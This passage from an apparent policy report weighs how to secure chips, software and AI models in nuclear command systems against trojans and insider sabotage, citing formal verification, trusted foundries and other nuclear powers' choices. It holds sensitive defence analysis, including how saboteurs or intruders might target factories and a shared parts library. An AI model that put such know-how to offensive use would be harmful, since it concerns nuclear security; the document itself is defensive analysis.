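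A government can also buy a programmable chip and load the secret function after delivery. The Pentagon tried this approach with chips for military GPS receivers. A saboteur in the factory would not know what the chip would do, but could still tamper with the circuit that loads or protects the program. The Actel dispute concerned a test port on this kind of chip.

### Radiation hardening and the parts library

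Radiation can change a stored bit, slow a circuit or destroy it. ASDNews' *DOD Taking Measures to Protect Nuclear Weapons, Space Assets*, a 2021 Pentagon release, lists the usual defences: building the chip on an insulating layer, including spare circuits, changing the circuit design and shielding the chip.

Much of NC3 needs less protection than a warhead. Officials told GAO that Pentagon systems do not need chips as hardened as the NNSA's, which gives the Pentagon more possible suppliers. SkyWater Technology's *MPW Shuttles for Early Access Partners to begin Q4 of 2020* (2020) announced that the company, a commercial trusted foundry, had licensed a 90-nanometre hardened process from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Pentagon was funding the company's work with up to $170 million. GAO described what appears to be the same contract and said the NNSA was discussing whether the factory could one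 day make warhead chips too, which would provide a second source for the chips Sandia makes.

A radiation-hardened chip can still contain a trojan, and the extra circuits that correct radiation errors may make the trojan's effects harder to notice. Buyers who need hardened chips and buyers who need secure ones tend to use the same few specialised factories, so a programme that already pays for hardened chips can get a trusted source at comparatively little extra cost.

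In 2021 the Pentagon opened a shared library of radiation-hardened parts. Until then, engineers had no central place to check which parts the government had already certified. The library lets military programmes, NASA and the Energy Department look up parts and their sources, and reuse designs that the government owns. Separate NC3 programmes could also use it to discover that they depend on the same chip.

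If more programmes choose parts from the same list, though, more of them will share any weakness in those parts. A private company, Nimbis Services, also hosts the library in the cloud, and an intruder could use it to pick a target. The library's benefit probably outweighs these risks, because programmes shared parts before it existed, and officials need to know which parts are shared before they can spread the risk across different ones.

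### Software small enough to prove

Governments can write their own software much more easily than they can make their own chips. But replacing a commercial program means giving up years of corrections by its maker and users, and new code has new mistakes. Purpose-built software makes the most sense where the program can be short. A program that checks the signature and format of a launch order does not need a web browser, a printer driver or most of what comes with a commercial operating system.

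Formal verification, which engineers also use on chip designs, is then practical. The best-known software example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core part of an operating system and allocates memory and keeps programs separate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published the proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and took about two person-years to design and write. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years for seL4 itself, or about 20 including the tools and methods the team developed. The team had found 16 faults in the C code through testing, and found 144 more while working on the proof.

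At a rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a 10,000-line message checker would take about 13 person-years. Verifying a program of 8 million lines, the minimum that Lin gives for the F-35, would take about 10,000 person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because proofs tend to grow faster than the programs they cover. AI systems can now write some of these proofs, and a small checking program can confirm each step, so no one has to trust the AI. This may greatly reduce the work of verification, but people will still have to decide what the program should do and write that down correctly.

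The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the processor worked correctly. The team later checked the compiled machine code directly for one family of processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. A group in France led by Xavier Leroy instead wrote a C compiler, CompCert, and proved that it translates programs faithfully. None of this work would expose a trojan in the processor, so a proven program for nuclear command should ideally run on a chip from a trusted factory.

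A verified kernel can also make a large commercial program less dangerous. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had engineers use seL4 to separate the programs on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers started with control of one unimportant program and could not reach the flight controls. A command post could isolate a commercial mapping program in the same way, but the kernel could not check whether the map was correct.

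### Three ways to get a model

A government can train a model from scratch on its own data, adapt a model with published weights, or buy one from a commercial developer. The table compares what each option needs.

| | Train from scratch | Adapt published weights | Buy a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Government sensor records, documents and simulations | The first developer's data, plus government examples | Mostly the developer's choice |
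| Computing for training | One machine for a small classifier; thousands of processors for a large language model | From one machine to a few dozen | None, unless the government adapts the model |
| Staff | Researchers, data specialists, engineers and testers | A smaller team of the same kind | Mainly testers and people who manage the contract |
| What still comes from outside | Processors, compilers and the training framework | The same, plus the base weights | The same, plus the model, its safeguards and its updates |

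The training framework is the software library that adjusts the model's weights. Most developers use PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. PyTorch depends on other libraries and on software from the processor manufacturer.

The amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 64 of them would finish in 38 days. A weapons laboratory could afford that. Meta used about 450 times as much computing for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and some developers have since gone further.

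Data would be a bigger obstacle, because a defence ministry probably has far less than two trillion tokens of usable text in its own files. If the government added text from the internet, it would again depend on strangers, although it could choose and record what it used.

A model that sorts radar tracks does not need to be trained on text. It could be small, and a warning command has plenty of records of satellites, debris and test launches to train it on. But nobody has data from a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate one, and the model might learn a quirk of the simulator instead of the signs of a real missile. Training in-house removes the outside developer, but it does not prevent accidental faults like this one or remove the risk of a dishonest employee.

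A very small model could run on the kind of chip that Sandia makes. If the model had 10,000 weights and the chip could do a million multiplications a second, each decision would take about a hundredth of a second. Engineers could write the program that runs it by hand in a few hundred lines, without any outside framework. They might also be able to prove some things about its behaviour. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several safety properties of networks that were designed to keep aircraft from colliding and had 300 artificial neurons each. But a model this small may not do much better than a set of fixed rules, which would be easier to understand.

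No government can yet separate a large model to the same degree. Even Sandia buys its most powerful computers commercially. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia's weapons simulations have run on chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD for more than a decade. These companies now design mainly for AI, which needs less precise arithmetic than physics does, and supplies are short. Sandia has therefore been testing processors from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. Sandia can choose among suppliers but cannot make such a chip itself.

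If the government wants control over a planning or translation tool, adapting published weights is probably its best choice, because it can keep its own copy of the model and decide when to change it. A commercial model may perform better. With either one, the government has to accept that the base model could have been compromised in a way it cannot detect.

### Objections to separation

Most arguments against nuclear-only components are about reliability. Millions of people use a popular processor or library, and they find faults that a few hundred military users never would. An outside engineer found the XZ backdoor, for example. A separate system would lose that help. The loss matters a lot for anything as complicated as a modern processor, but less for a simple component, since engineers can test a small circuit thoroughly and prove properties of a short program.

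Separate equipment also tends to become outdated. Sandia starts research on the chips for a new weapon 10 to 15 years before the first one is finished, and the weapon then serves for decades. Gardner's *An Examination of the US NC3 Industrial and Innovation Base* (2019) also reports that companies found it difficult to attract and keep skilled staff in a field where "systems are built once every 25 years", though it offers its wider conclusions only as working hypotheses for a course at the National Defense University. A government that owns the design and the factory can make an old chip again instead of searching for one among brokers, but only if the factory stays open and somebody still knows how to run it.

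Gardner also warned that NC3 has few producers and often only one for a given product. A nuclear-only factory worsens this dependence. A fire at Sandia, for example, could stop production of every chip that only Sandia makes. The government can limit this risk by stockpiling finished chips, as long as it keeps testing them for ageing, and by qualifying a second factory in advance. Using two factories will cost more, but it also reduces the chance that one saboteur could reach every channel.

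The hardest objection to answer is that insiders at a plant working only for nuclear command would be easier to target. Everyone there knows where the products are going, and a foreign intelligence service knows whom to recruit, whereas workers in a commercial factory seldom know who will use a particular chip. The government could exploit this by buying ordinary chips through an ordinary company and choosing some at random, so that an attacker would have to alter the whole product line. But this would protect only against an attack aimed at nuclear command, not against a flaw already in every chip.

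Anonymous buying therefore suits general-purpose computers, which the government could never make itself. Dedicated production makes more sense for a device that holds secret keys, because even the best commercial chip would need a secret design or program to do that job. Security clearances, independent checks of the design file and imaging of finished chips can then all make it harder for an insider to compromise the device.

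### What other nuclear powers have chosen

Other governments publish even less than the United States about the components of their command systems. Most of what is known comes from their wider military and computer industries.

Russia has tried hardest, at least in principle, to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Soviet engineers built their own Elbrus-2 computers for Moscow's missile defence system, and Russian companies still design Elbrus processors. The armed forces have adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system built from open-source software. But the Taiwanese company TSMC made the more advanced Russian processors until sanctions stopped it in 2022, and Russia's own factories are many generations behind. That year the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component. Most of this equipment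 was conventional, so the findings do not show what is in Russia's nuclear command posts.

China has a better industrial base for a separate supply chain. The government has told state bodies to replace foreign processors and operating systems. Its National University of Defense Technology developed the Kylin operating system, although early versions borrowed heavily from an American open-source one. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, can make chips of the 7-nanometre class, but largely on foreign machines. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says China is advancing rapidly towards its own complete set of AI technology. China could probably build a modern command system with fewer foreign parts than any other state except the United States, but whether it has done so is not public.

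Britain openly relies on the United States for its Trident missiles, which come from a shared pool, and for some non-nuclear warhead parts. By 2008 the Royal Navy had also fitted the submarines that carry these missiles with a combat system based on Microsoft Windows. That system handles sonar and tactical information, and its use does not show that launch orders pass through Windows. The British government says it can use its weapons without American permission. That claim is about who gives the order, so it can be true even if many of the parts are American.

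In the 1960s the United States refused to let France's nuclear weapons programme buy a powerful American computer, and in 1966 France began subsidising its own computer industry. The programme now buys supercomputers from the French company Bull, whose parent agreed in 2025 to sell that business to the French state. But France still has to import the most complicated part, the processor. The Tera 100, which Bull delivered to the weapons programme in 2010, ran on Intel processors.

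### Functions worth separating

A function is a good candidate for separation if it is small, rarely changes and would do great harm if someone subverted it. The table sorts the main functions of a command system on that basis. The sorting is a judgment based on the costs and limits above, since no government has published such a plan.

| Function | Could it be nuclear-only? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
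| Storing keys and authenticating orders | Yes, both chip and software | Insiders, and the cost of small orders |
| Checking the format of messages between networks | Yes, both chip and software | Engineers must repeat the proof when formats change |
| Comparing redundant channels | Yes, both chip and software | Deciding which channel to believe |
| Raising an alert by a fixed rule | Yes, if the data arrives in a simple form | The sensors and their processors come from elsewhere |
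| Receiving launch orders by radio | Mostly | Some radio parts have only commercial makers |
| Processing radar and satellite signals | Software only, in most cases | It needs fast modern processors |
| Planning and combining many sources of data | No | Programs are too large to rewrite or prove |
| Running large AI models | No | Processors, data and base models all come from outside |

The items in the first three rows could be cheap to develop. The hypothetical chip order costs $50 million. Proving a 10,000-line program would take 13 person-years, or about $4 million at $300,000 per person-year. The total of $54 million is about 0.35% of average annual US spending on NC3. A second, independent design would roughly double the cost.

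Installing the device could cost much more than designing it. Engineers would have to fit it to terminals from several programmes, repeat their tests and train crews, and late changes can be expensive, as they were with the warhead capacitors. The military services also pay for their own systems, so each would need a reason to buy a part that mainly protects the whole NC3 system. The cheapest time to add the device is when a programme is already replacing the equipment around it. Many American NC3 programmes are doing that now, and the next replacement could be perhaps 25 years away.
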